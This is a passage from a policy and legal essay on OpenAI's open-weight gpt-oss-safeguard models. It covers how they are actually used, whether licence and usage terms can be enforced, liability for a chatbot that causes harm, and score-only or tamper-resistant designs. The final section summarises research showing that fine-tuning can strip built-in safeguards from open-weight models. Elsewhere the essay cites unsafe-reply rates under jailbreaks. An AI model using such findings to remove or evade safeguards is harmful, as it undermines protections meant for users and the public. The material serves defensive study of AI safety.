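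Download counts don't show what a model is used for either. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a detector of explicit images. They could say only that people were "perhaps" using it for content moderation, even though the model only classifies images. Because gpt-oss-safeguard can also chat, its downloads are even weaker evidence of what people wanted it for.

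Counting derivatives would not help much. Hugging Face builds its family trees from what uploaders declare, so they omit versions that companies keep private and can misplace public ones. For example, scikit-plots' *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* is a re-upload of OpenAI's smaller safety model, including the text of OpenAI's model card. It had 15 downloads in the month to 30 June 2026. Its listed parent is gpt-oss-20b, presumably because the uploader copied OpenAI's metadata, so a count of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's descendants would miss it. Even a complete count would not show whether a model had been fine-tuned into a better filter or a chatbot.

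Traffic through a hosted service is a closer measure of actual use. On one day in April 2026, OpenRouter recorded 308 million prompt tokens, 35.9 million reasoning tokens and 7.59 million answer tokens for the smaller safety model. It didn't publish the number of requests, but readers can estimate it from these totals by assuming different answer lengths.

| Assumed average answer | Requests that day | Prompt per request | Reasoning per request |
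|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, such as a label with a short reason | about 380,000 | about 810 tokens | about 95 tokens |
| 200 tokens, such as a chat reply | about 38,000 | about 8,100 tokens | about 950 tokens |

The first row looks like content moderation, since a prompt of 810 tokens would hold a policy of the length ROOST and OpenAI recommend, plus a short message to check. The second row could be a chatbot, because chat software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, so prompts soon get long. Labelling seems somewhat more likely, since 950 tokens is a lot of reasoning for an ordinary chat reply. The day's traffic could also have been a mixture.

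OpenRouter also lists the public apps that send a model the most traffic, and describes the list as a good signal of real workloads. In October 2026, a copy of OpenRouter's page on another website listed ISEKAI ZERO, a game in which people go on adventures with AI characters, as the top app for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The game accounted for 3.08 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the second app, a moderation hub. In another copy from later that month, the game was still first, with 595 million tokens, and a company's content-safety gateway was fourth.

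The list shows who sent the tokens but not what they were for, so the role-play game's traffic doesn't establish that people are chatting with gpt-oss-safeguard. The game has an obvious need for a filter, because players type whatever they like and some of them are probably children. Checking every message and reply against a policy would generate a lot of traffic even if no player ever talked to the model.

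### Three cases involving general models

Public disputes show more clearly how developers and platforms respond when someone uses a model in a way they didn't want. The best-known cases concern general-purpose models.

The case closest to OpenAI's advice involves Google's Gemma. In late 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google replied publicly that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, but developers could still use the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

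The senator hadn't broken any rule by asking Gemma a question, and neither had anyone else who used it that way. Google had particular users in mind for the model, much as OpenAI does for gpt-oss-safeguard, but had put it behind a text box on a public website. Withdrawing it from that site dealt effectively with casual users, who were the source of the complaint and were unlikely to download the weights and run the model themselves.

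Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated the policy, and that one outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

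Meta could not take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on policy for open-weight models, treats the episode as a sign that developers often have limited ability to enforce licence terms, and concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim, and this one is unusual. A foreign army is among the users least likely to respond to legal threats from an American company, while a start-up in California with investors and customers would have much more to lose by ignoring them.

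In the third case, a platform acted rather than the original model's developer. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for racist and abusive content. He let the result, GPT-4chan, post on the forum without telling its users, and published the weights on Hugging Face. Many researchers objected. Hugging Face first restricted access, then disabled downloads and left up a page explaining why. GPT-J's permissive licence allowed Kilcher to fine-tune it without asking anyone. People who had already downloaded GPT-4chan kept it, and copies remained available elsewhere.

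### What each response can achieve

A developer has to learn of an unwanted use before it can respond. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.1% of models had licences that restrict behaviour, apparently out of the roughly 650,000 on Hugging Face that had any licence. It describes tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can find projects that load a model, but it is much worse at detecting what the projects do with it. The paper suggests better channels for public complaints, and watermarks and other methods of tracing a model's output to its source.

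Tracing output back to the model would be of limited use for gpt-oss-safeguard, because outsiders normally don't see a filter's output. A watermark could in principle identify the model behind a chatbot, whose output they do see. But watermarks work best on long texts, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can usually leave the watermark out.

A developer can make its position public with very little effort, even when it no longer controls the weights. Meta told other companies and governments where it stood, though its statement had no effect on the tool that the Chinese researchers had built. OpenAI could do the same if a popular app were found to be using gpt-oss-safeguard for chat. It would have to phrase the statement as advice, and the app's makers could reasonably answer that the licence allows what they are doing. A polite email suggesting gpt-oss instead might achieve more,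 since switching is easy.

Control over hosted access is stronger because it changes what people can do. Google used it within days of the complaint. OpenAI has less of this control over gpt-oss-safeguard because it doesn't host the model. Companies such as Amazon and Groq do, and they could refuse requests that don't include a policy. But they have no obvious reason to turn away paying customers, and Apache 2.0 gives OpenAI no right to require it. Even if they did refuse, a determined user could paste in a meaningless policy or download the weights.

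When a platform such as Hugging Face removes a model, the model becomes harder to find. This affects casual users more than committed ones, and it works best before many people have copies. Removing gpt-oss-safeguard would be far out of proportion, because it would take a useful filter away from everyone to stop a few people from chatting with it.

Community pressure helped bring about the limits on GPT-4chan, but *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how it works in ordinary cases. The researchers looked for incompatible licences in 12,180 software projects and the models and datasets behind them, and reported 60 incompatibilities to the people responsible. By the time the paper was written, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Six of the confirmed ones involved licences written for AI models, such as Llama 2's.

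Eight fixes out of 60 is a low rate, though some developers may have responded later. Wang and colleagues found that developers on GitHub closed 61% of licence questions within a day, while half of those about language models on Hugging Face were still unresolved after two years. The researchers counted combining the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences as a conflict because the two differ on patents and attribution, but many programmers would ignore such a report. The fixes probably often corrected a licence label, which doesn't change how anyone uses the model.

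### Which cases become public

The Gemma, Llama and GPT-4chan cases are poor evidence of what usually happens, because each became known for unusual reasons. A senator complained about Gemma, the Chinese researchers described their work with Llama in published papers, and Kilcher made a video about his own GPT-4chan experiment. A company that quietly runs gpt-oss-safeguard as a help-desk assistant gives reporters little reason to notice or cover it.

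Press reports can greatly misrepresent how common each kind of use is. Suppose, for illustration, that developers built ten military projects on open models and 10,000 chatbots on safety models. If the press found one in ten of the military projects and one in 100,000 of the chatbots, newspapers would carry about one military story and most likely none about chatbots, although the chatbots were a thousand times as common. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that people follow OpenAI's advice.

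Usage terms also succeed in ways that get no publicity, such as when a developer reads the model card and switches to gpt-oss, or when a company changes its product after getting an email from a model's developer. Famous cases therefore probably make usage terms look less effective than they are, at least among companies that care about their reputation.

The licence studies avoid this problem because the researchers counted every project that met their criteria, dramatic or not. But they could count only public code, mostly code that uses popular models. Companies' moderation systems are usually private, so such samples probably underrepresent safety models.

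The companies that host gpt-oss-safeguard can more easily find out how people use it. If its privacy terms allow, a host could take a random sample of requests and publish the share that included a policy and asked for a label. With 1,000 requests, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The result would show how people use the model, not just who has it, but it would cover only that host's customers, who may behave differently from people who run the weights themselves.

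## Whether use restrictions on released weights are legally binding

OpenAI's advice to use gpt-oss-safeguard for safety work and gpt-oss for everything else creates no legal duty. A developer that wants to legally bind users has two main options. It can have them promise by contract to keep to certain uses, or it can use a property right, usually copyright, to permit use only on certain conditions.

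Contract and copyright claims are both weaker for model weights than for ordinary software. People often get weights without agreeing to any terms, and it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in them. No court appears to have decided whether a developer can enforce a use restriction on released weights, so lawyers have to argue from mostly American cases about websites, software and databases.

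### Notice and agreement

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and courts are reluctant to find agreement if a person had no fair chance to notice the terms. The standard example is *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). Kevin Nguyen sued the bookseller for cancelling his online order of two discounted tablets, and Barnes & Noble argued that its website's terms of use required him to go to arbitration. A link to the terms appeared on every page, near the buttons he clicked to check out, but nothing told him that buying something meant accepting them. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that he had not agreed to the terms.

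An earlier case, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), is closer to downloading a model. Netscape offered free software through a download button and mentioned the licence only where users would have to scroll down to see it. The court held that users did not accept the licence by clicking the button.

Courts are much more willing to enforce terms that a user has to accept with a click. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the legal standard for notice as low, and notes that Meta makes people accept a licence before they download Llama models from its official pages. Meta therefore probably has a contract with anyone who gets Llama Guard 4 that way. OpenAI probably has no contract with most people who download gpt-oss-safeguard, because the download page doesn't mention the usage policy. It might have one with a company whose lawyers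 had read the policy, since actual knowledge can make up for poor notice. But that company would have promised only to obey the law.

A contract with the first user also doesn't bind later users. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy of Llama Guard 4 hasn't agreed to Meta's terms. Meta may have a claim against the uploader, but that does little to stop people who already have the copy from using it.

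A developer may have little to claim even from a user who did agree to the restriction. The usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss. OpenAI gives away both gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, so it would struggle to show that it lost anything when a company used gpt-oss-safeguard instead of gpt-oss for chat.

### Licence conditions

Copyright would solve several of these problems. It applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence, and a court can order an infringer to stop. Open-source licences normally rely on it. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission.

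In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence can be copyright infringement. Robert Jacobsen led a group that gave away model railway software it had written, under a licence that required users to keep the authors' names and describe any changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the group's files into a commercial product without doing either. The trial judge treated the requirements as ordinary promises, but the appeals court ruled that they were conditions because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them.

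Section 4 of Apache 2.0 uses similar wording for its redistribution rules. If copyright covers the gpt-oss-safeguard weights, a company that passed them on without the licence text could be infringing OpenAI's copyright. Using the weights to build a chatbot would not infringe it, because Apache 2.0 sets no conditions on the purpose of use.

Even if OpenAI had added such a condition, the condition might have failed because of another case that Henderson and Lemley cite, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard's terms for World of Warcraft prohibited bots, programs that play the game for a person, and MDY sold one. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used the bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, since the ban had no close connection to copying, altering or distributing the game. A ban on chatbots looks similar, because a computer loads the same weights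 in the same way whether it labels forum posts or answers customers. A court could therefore treat "safety uses only" as just a promise, even if OpenAI owned the copyright and called the term a condition.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect weights. They compare training a model to prompting an image generator. The US Copyright Office likens prompting to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and does not treat the person who wrote the prompt as the author of the picture. In training, engineers similarly choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a formula for turning an input into an output.

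Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though it is also functional and unreadable. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights are not a translation of human-written text in the same way. This is a good reply, but a developer could still argue that its engineers make many creative choices. OpenAI, for example, had to choose the policies, examples and human experts for training its internal tool Safety Reasoner. However, those choices affect the weights only indirectly. The cost of training does not support a copyright claim either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone does not earn a copyright.

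Developers could try to claim copyright in the software that runs the model instead of in the weights. Copyright probably does protect that software, but users can easily switch to other software, and many people already run gpt-oss-safeguard with programs from LM Studio or Ollama. Developers could also try to claim the training data as a compilation, but they mostly don't own that data, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatic collection and filtering is creative enough for copyright protection.

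Recent rulings support parts of this argument but don't settle it. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington refused because the copyright statute requires a human author, as Penn Libraries explain. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Garrett Ham's blog. OpenAI would presumably name its engineers as authors instead, and a court would then have to decide whether they contributed enough.

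Courts require little creativity for a person's own writing to qualify for copyright. In September 2026 another federal appeals court found 2,243 Westlaw headnotes original enough, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Headnotes are short summaries of legal points, which editors had written for the legal research service. Nobody chooses the value of an individual weight the way an editor chooses the words of a headnote. The American decisions that The Rio Times describes concern whether developers may train on other people's works, not whether they own the result.

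According to Intellepedia's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy, because it does not store copies of the other people's pictures it learned from. The ruling makes it harder to use an unusual strategy that Henderson and Lemley imagine, in which a developer trains a model to memorise text the developer owns, then claims copyright in the weights because they contain that text. They think a developer is unlikely to try this, since copyright owners use the same theory to sue AI companies.

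The answer could differ outside the United States. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. This might help a developer there, although nobody seems to have tested it with weights. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law.

The case against copyright in weights is stronger than the case for it, but a developer could reasonably hope to persuade a court that copyright applies.

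### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even if copyright doesn't protect weights, US copyright law may block a contract claim to enforce use restrictions on them. It overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, when they would give someone the equivalent of a copyright. This rule, called preemption, can apply even to material that copyright deliberately leaves free for everyone, such as facts.

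Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract's restrictions on use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court refused to enforce a website's ban on copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, because Genius did not own the lyrics and its contract claim was too close to a copyright claim.

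In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts from X, which X's terms prohibited. Judge William Alsup in California held that X could not use standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under these rules, because they restrict copying and serve the developer's commercial interests. They think narrow bans on harmful uses have a better chance. For example, a ban on impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, which are separate from copyright.

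A safety-only restriction falls between the two. It limits what the weights are used for rather than copying, which helps the developer's case. But most of what it would prohibit is harmless, such as summarising a company's own files, so the developer could not easily claim to be protecting the public. A court that followed *ProCD* might enforce the restriction against someone who had clicked "I agree". A judge who took Alsup's view would have less reason to make an exception for it than for a ban on impersonation.

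The American law against computer hacking would not help enforce use restrictions either. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to access a computer system do not break that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who runs gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot on their own machine isn't even accessing OpenAI's computers.

### Whether Apache 2.0 leaves room for a usage policy

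As Chae and colleagues argue, the broad grant in section 2 of Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use within the licence itself. But the licence doesn't stop OpenAI from making a separate contract that restricts use. If OpenAI had made people click a promise not to use gpt-oss-safeguard for chat before they could download it, using the model for chat would break that promise. It would not infringe copyright, because section 2 allows it.

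Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Courts often interpret contradictory standard terms against the party that wrote them, and OpenAI would have told users in one document that they could use the model for anything and in another that they could not. The promise also wouldn't bind people who download a re-uploaded copy, because section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives each recipient their own licence and section 4 doesn't require anyone to pass on a separate promise. Apache 2.0 therefore leaves some legal room for a usage policy, but not enough to make it an effective limit on released weights.

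If the weights are not subject to copyright, users would not need the copyright permission in section 2, and OpenAI could not use copyright to enforce the conditions in section 4.

### The dispute over responsible-AI licences

Some developers have abandoned standard open-source licences so they can forbid harmful uses. The best-known alternatives are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, which let people use, change and share a model but prohibit certain listed uses. These prohibitions break the Open Source Initiative's rule against excluding fields of activity.

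Supporters of the open-source rule point out that developers combine many components in one product, which has to satisfy every licence. If ten components came with ten different lists of forbidden uses, a small company would need a lawyer to find out what it could do. The lists can also block useful work. One version of the licence for Stable Diffusion prohibits using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. If a safety model had the same term, a patients' forum might be afraid to use it to flag posts that misread a test result. Henderson and Lemley think that blanket bans on medical uses could do real social harm if they became common.

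Supporters of RAILs argue that without them, a developer who releases a model openly has no formal ground for objecting to harmful use. Private terms can also cover some conduct that governments can't prohibit. For example, the First Amendment limits what American lawmakers can do about hate speech and disinformation, but it doesn't stop a company from making users promise to avoid them. Chae and colleagues argue that standard policies aimed at specific high-risk uses would reduce uncertainty, including for researchers. That is a fair reply to the complaint about ten different lists if developers adopt the same one.

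Their answer to the problem of enforcement is weaker. They suggest making people acknowledge safety information before downloading, letting users report abuse, rewarding responsible developers with more visibility, and having platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could help, but most would work equally well without a restrictive licence. Their revised version of Apache 2.0 would extend the grant from copyright to "other relevant rights". Broader wording won't create rights the developer doesn't have, and the licence would still need each user's agreement.

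Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to forbid harmful uses directly. They worry that companies would enforce terms that protect their business long before those that protect the public. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, banned using the model's output to improve other large language models, a restriction Meta later dropped. Legislatures are slow and may never act, but their laws apply to everyone, and the public has some say in them.

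None of this does much to support a safety-only licence. The best argument for RAILs is that they prohibit harmful conduct. A safety-only licence would prohibit harmless uses such as a homework helper and might permit harmful ones such as government censorship, so even someone who favours RAILs could reasonably oppose it.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's stated purpose can affect who is responsible for an AI system, although the Act doesn't make it illegal to ignore the developer's recommendation. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, marketing and technical documents. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from that purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse. OpenAI would struggle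 to argue that chat is an unforeseeable use of gpt-oss-safeguard, because it tested the models as chatbots in case people used them that way.

These definitions cover systems, but gpt-oss-safeguard is a model. It becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface and other software. If a company builds a chatbot from the downloaded weights and runs it under its own name, the company is the chatbot's provider from the start. A shop's customer chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the provider's main duty is to design it to let people know they are dealing with an AI.

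Article 25 covers people who change an existing system. Suppose a company sells a finished moderation tool built on gpt-oss-safeguard, and a recruiter reconfigures it to reject job applications. The Act lists selecting job applicants as a high-risk use, so by changing the tool's purpose, the recruiter becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on duties such as risk management and technical documentation. The seller stops being the provider of that system but normally has to give the recruiter information and technical help. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such uses until December 2027.

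Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the seller does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This applies even if the recruiter never agreed to that statement. OpenAI's phrase "intended for safety use cases" is probably too vague to have this effect, so a seller that wants this protection should mention high-risk uses explicitly.

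The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that comes to:

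- gpt-oss-120b: 2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations
- gpt-oss-20b: about 3 × 10²³ operations

Both are above the Commission's threshold and below 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The safety models were made from these two, so they probably also qualify as general-purpose, unless the Commission considers their purpose too narrow. Their ability to answer ordinary questions would be evidence that it isn't.

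A use restriction could therefore make OpenAI lose the exemption for open-source models. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence has to let people use, change and share the model freely. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that limits the number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. The guidelines allow some proportionate terms that keep a model out of uses with serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. A safety-only licence would forbid much more than that, including the homework helper. Losing the exemption would add only a modest burden, because OpenAI has probably already written most of the technical documentation it would have to prepare for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

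Under a rough test in the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A company that trains gpt-oss-safeguard on a few thousand customer conversations would use far less. Gomes criticises this approach because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. The criticism is sound as it applies to models, but the company would still be responsible for the chatbot it built.

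### A customer chatbot that causes harm

In a hypothetical case, a heater shop runs gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as a customer chatbot. A customer asks whether she can use a gas patio heater indoors, and the chatbot tells her that it's fine with a window open. She follows the advice and suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The heater's manual warned against indoor use, but she had not read it.

Her best claim is against the shop, which chose the model, put it in front of customers and let it answer safety questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling isn't binding elsewhere, but other courts would probably rule similarly. The shop might argue that the customer should have read the manual, and that argument could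 reduce her compensation. If the shop relies on a website notice telling customers not to trust the chatbot, it faces the same notice problem as Barnes & Noble.

OpenAI's recommendation would help her show that the shop was careless, because the shop used a model against its developer's advice when a more suitable one was free. It would be less help in showing that the carelessness caused her injury, which she also has to do. The two smaller models were about equally bad at answering factual questions from memory in OpenAI's tests, so the shop could argue that gpt-oss would have given the same wrong answer.

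For other kinds of harm, published scores allow a rough estimate of the share of the safety model's unsafe replies that switching to gpt-oss would have prevented. If the safety model gives an unsafe reply with probability p₁ and gpt-oss with probability p₂, that share is about (p₁ − p₂)/p₁. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so she would want the share to exceed 50%.

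| Type of request | Unsafe replies per 1,000, safeguard-20b | Unsafe replies per 1,000, gpt-oss-20b | Share that switching would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | 343 | 256 | 25% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 140 | 101 | 28% |
| Self-harm, intent | 165 | 107 | 35% |
| Non-violent crime, with a jailbreak | 84 | 40 | 52% |

Only the last of these exceeds 50%, and only slightly. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's test conversations resemble the one that caused the harm, which they may not. Still, a claimant would usually do better to argue that the shop should not have let any untested model answer safety questions. That argument hardly depends on which model OpenAI recommended.

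A claim against OpenAI would be much harder. OpenAI had no dealings with the customer, and the shop decided to use the model for chat. OpenAI would argue that its recommendation steered developers away from this use. The customer would answer that OpenAI expected some developers to use the model for chat anyway, and could add that the recommendation is a poor warning because it doesn't mention any danger. OpenAI could respond that it published the lower safety scores, though a shop would have to read the technical report to find them.

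American courts have only begun to decide when a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims over her son's death to proceed, including a claim against Google as a component maker, but did not decide whether the companies were liable. A company that publishes free weights and advises against using them for chat would have a better defence than one that helped build the chatbot.

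The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer about software. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. Gomes describes it as imposing liability on companies that deploy modified models. More precisely, it covers manufacturers and anyone who substantially modifies a product, so a shop that built its own chatbot could be liable even if it didn't change the weights. The shop might argue that bad information, not defective software, caused the customer's injury, and the directive does not treat information as a product. Courts have yet to decide how that distinction applies to chatbots.

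The directive gives OpenAI two possible defences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, before the new rules apply, and the directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It's debatable whether a free release by a large company falls within that exclusion. If a later version were covered, a court would consider how OpenAI had presented the model and how people could be expected to use it. The recommendation would help OpenAI on presentation, but its own chat tests would hurt it on expected use.

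The shop could try to recover its costs from OpenAI, but Apache 2.0 provides the model without warranty, makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose, and excludes most liability for damages. Those terms don't bind the customer, who never accepted the licence. OpenAI would have almost no claim against the shop, which didn't break the licence and didn't break the usage policy either, unless its chatbot was unlawful. If the customer won against both companies, OpenAI could ask the court to make the shop pay most of the compensation, and the recommendation would support that request.

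OpenAI could improve its legal position by stating the risk on the model card, for example that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gives more unsafe replies than gpt-oss-20b in chat and that nobody should rely on either for safety advice. A shop that ignored such a warning would find it much harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

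## Limits built into the model or into access to it

A company can turn gpt-oss-safeguard into a chatbot, whatever OpenAI recommends, because it has the weights and the model can generate any kind of text. A developer that wants a firmer limit can release a model that cannot generate text, train a model to be hard for others to adapt, or keep the weights on its own servers.

### Models that return only scores

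In October 2026, ROOST added PolicyLM-1.7B to its collection of open models. The company Musubi built this safety model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, call it a decision model, meaning it scores fixed answers and doesn't write a response. An operator supplies a policy and a message, and PolicyLM returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category in the policy.

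Generative models and decision models differ mainly in the last step. Both turn the text into lists of numbers that represent what they have read, and an output layer turns those numbers into a result. In a generative model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, which for gpt-oss means about 200,000 words and pieces of words. If h is the list of numbers at the end of the text so far, and w_v is the list of weights for token v, then

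P(next token = v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. This loop can produce a chatbot's reply as easily as a moderation label.

A decision model's output layer has one output per category and no vocabulary. A common form is

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_k + b)))

where h_k represents category k in the light of the message, w and b are learned weights, and s_k is the score. The model runs once and stops.

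*PolicyLM-1B*, the hosting company Baseten's page for a smaller Musubi model, describes a design of this kind. The operator's software joins the categories and the message into one string, with a marker before each category, and the model produces a score at each marker. The model has no chat template, and if asked for the capital of France, it would return only a score for each category.

GLiGuard and the small DistilBERT filter that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained have the same limit. An operator has to retrain the DistilBERT filter to add a category, whereas PolicyLM accepts new category names and short rules with each request.

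Developers choose this design mainly because it is faster and uses less computing. A generative model has to run more than a hundred times to write a label and a hundred tokens of reasoning. Ponak and colleagues write that generative models take seconds per check, too long for live chat, although they give no timings for PolicyLM. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of its total computing in some launches.

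### What operators give up

The operator loses the written reasons. If a marketplace's filter returns only a score of 0.31 for "prescription medicines", a moderator still has to read the listing to find the tablets. A seller who appeals will want an explanation, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users specific reasons when they remove a post. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for cases where explanations matter more than speed. Those explanations are not fully reliable, but a moderator can check them against the listing and the policy.

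PolicyLM-1B also follows the wording of a policy less closely. According to Baseten, it decides mostly from the content, and changing one clause of the policy won't reliably change the verdict. The marketplace that rewrote its rule from "selling" to "selling or giving away" might therefore get the same score for the free tablets as before. The policy and the message together also have to fit into 2,048 tokens. A 600-token policy leaves about 1,450 for the message, enough for a forum post but not for a long document.

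Under a custom policy, PolicyLM-1B by default flags a message if its highest category score reaches 0.115. A stricter setting, meant to reduce false alarms, raises the threshold to 0.435. A message whose highest score is 0.2, for "insults", is therefore flagged only under the default setting. The page calls the scores probabilities, but 0.2 doesn't mean a one-in-five chance, and an operator who used the natural-looking cut-off of 0.5 would miss many violations. The page recommends sending flagged messages to review and leaving bans to a person or a stronger model.

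An operator can recover some of what it loses by using two models. Ponak and colleagues describe a guide from ROOST and Musubi that covers when to pass content from a small model to a larger one. Suppose PolicyLM scores a million posts a day and the operator sends the 2% with the least certain scores to gpt-oss-safeguard. That slower model then reasons about only 20,000 posts, and moderators get an explanation for the cases most likely to need one. However, adding gpt-oss-safeguard means the operator again has a model that can chat.

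A score-only design does not restrict which subjects a model can score, so a government could use PolicyLM for censorship just as it could use gpt-oss-safeguard, and more cheaply.

The limit also applies only to the model as released. A determined person with the weights could change the output layer and train the model further, perhaps until it writes text. Few people would have reason to, because a converted 1.7-billion-parameter filter would probably be a poor chatbot and better ones are free to download. The design therefore works well against casual use for chat, which is most of what OpenAI's advice is about.

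### Training a model to resist adaptation

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to repurpose. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, call this aim non-fine-tunable learning. The model should stay good at its original task, but fine-tuning it for a restricted task should either give poor results or take as much effort as training a new model.

During training, the developer repeatedly simulates what an outsider might do. It makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on the restricted task, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy does worse. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

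L_keep(θ) + λ · E[L_block(a(θ))]

Here a(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning run a, and E is the average over many such runs. L_keep is small when the original model does its intended task well, and L_block is small when the fine-tuned copy fails at the restricted task. λ sets how much weight the developer gives to blocking relative to keeping.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and image generators, across seven restricted domains and six model architectures. They found that fine-tuning a protected model took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. However, an image model with a narrow job is very different from a language model that can apply any written policy.

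Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar objective to language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted a model that would still refuse harmful requests, or still lack knowledge of dangerous subjects, after fine-tuning. They report that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning but somewhat reduced the model's general knowledge.

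Qi, Wei and colleagues later re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that modest changes to the test conditions could make the protection disappear. A developer can simulate only some of the ways in which people might fine-tune a model, and a model that resists those may not resist the rest. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute also concluded in 2025 that current techniques against tampering were insufficient.

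A developer can also filter the pretraining data, removing documents on a dangerous subject before training begins rather than teaching the model to hide or suppress what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

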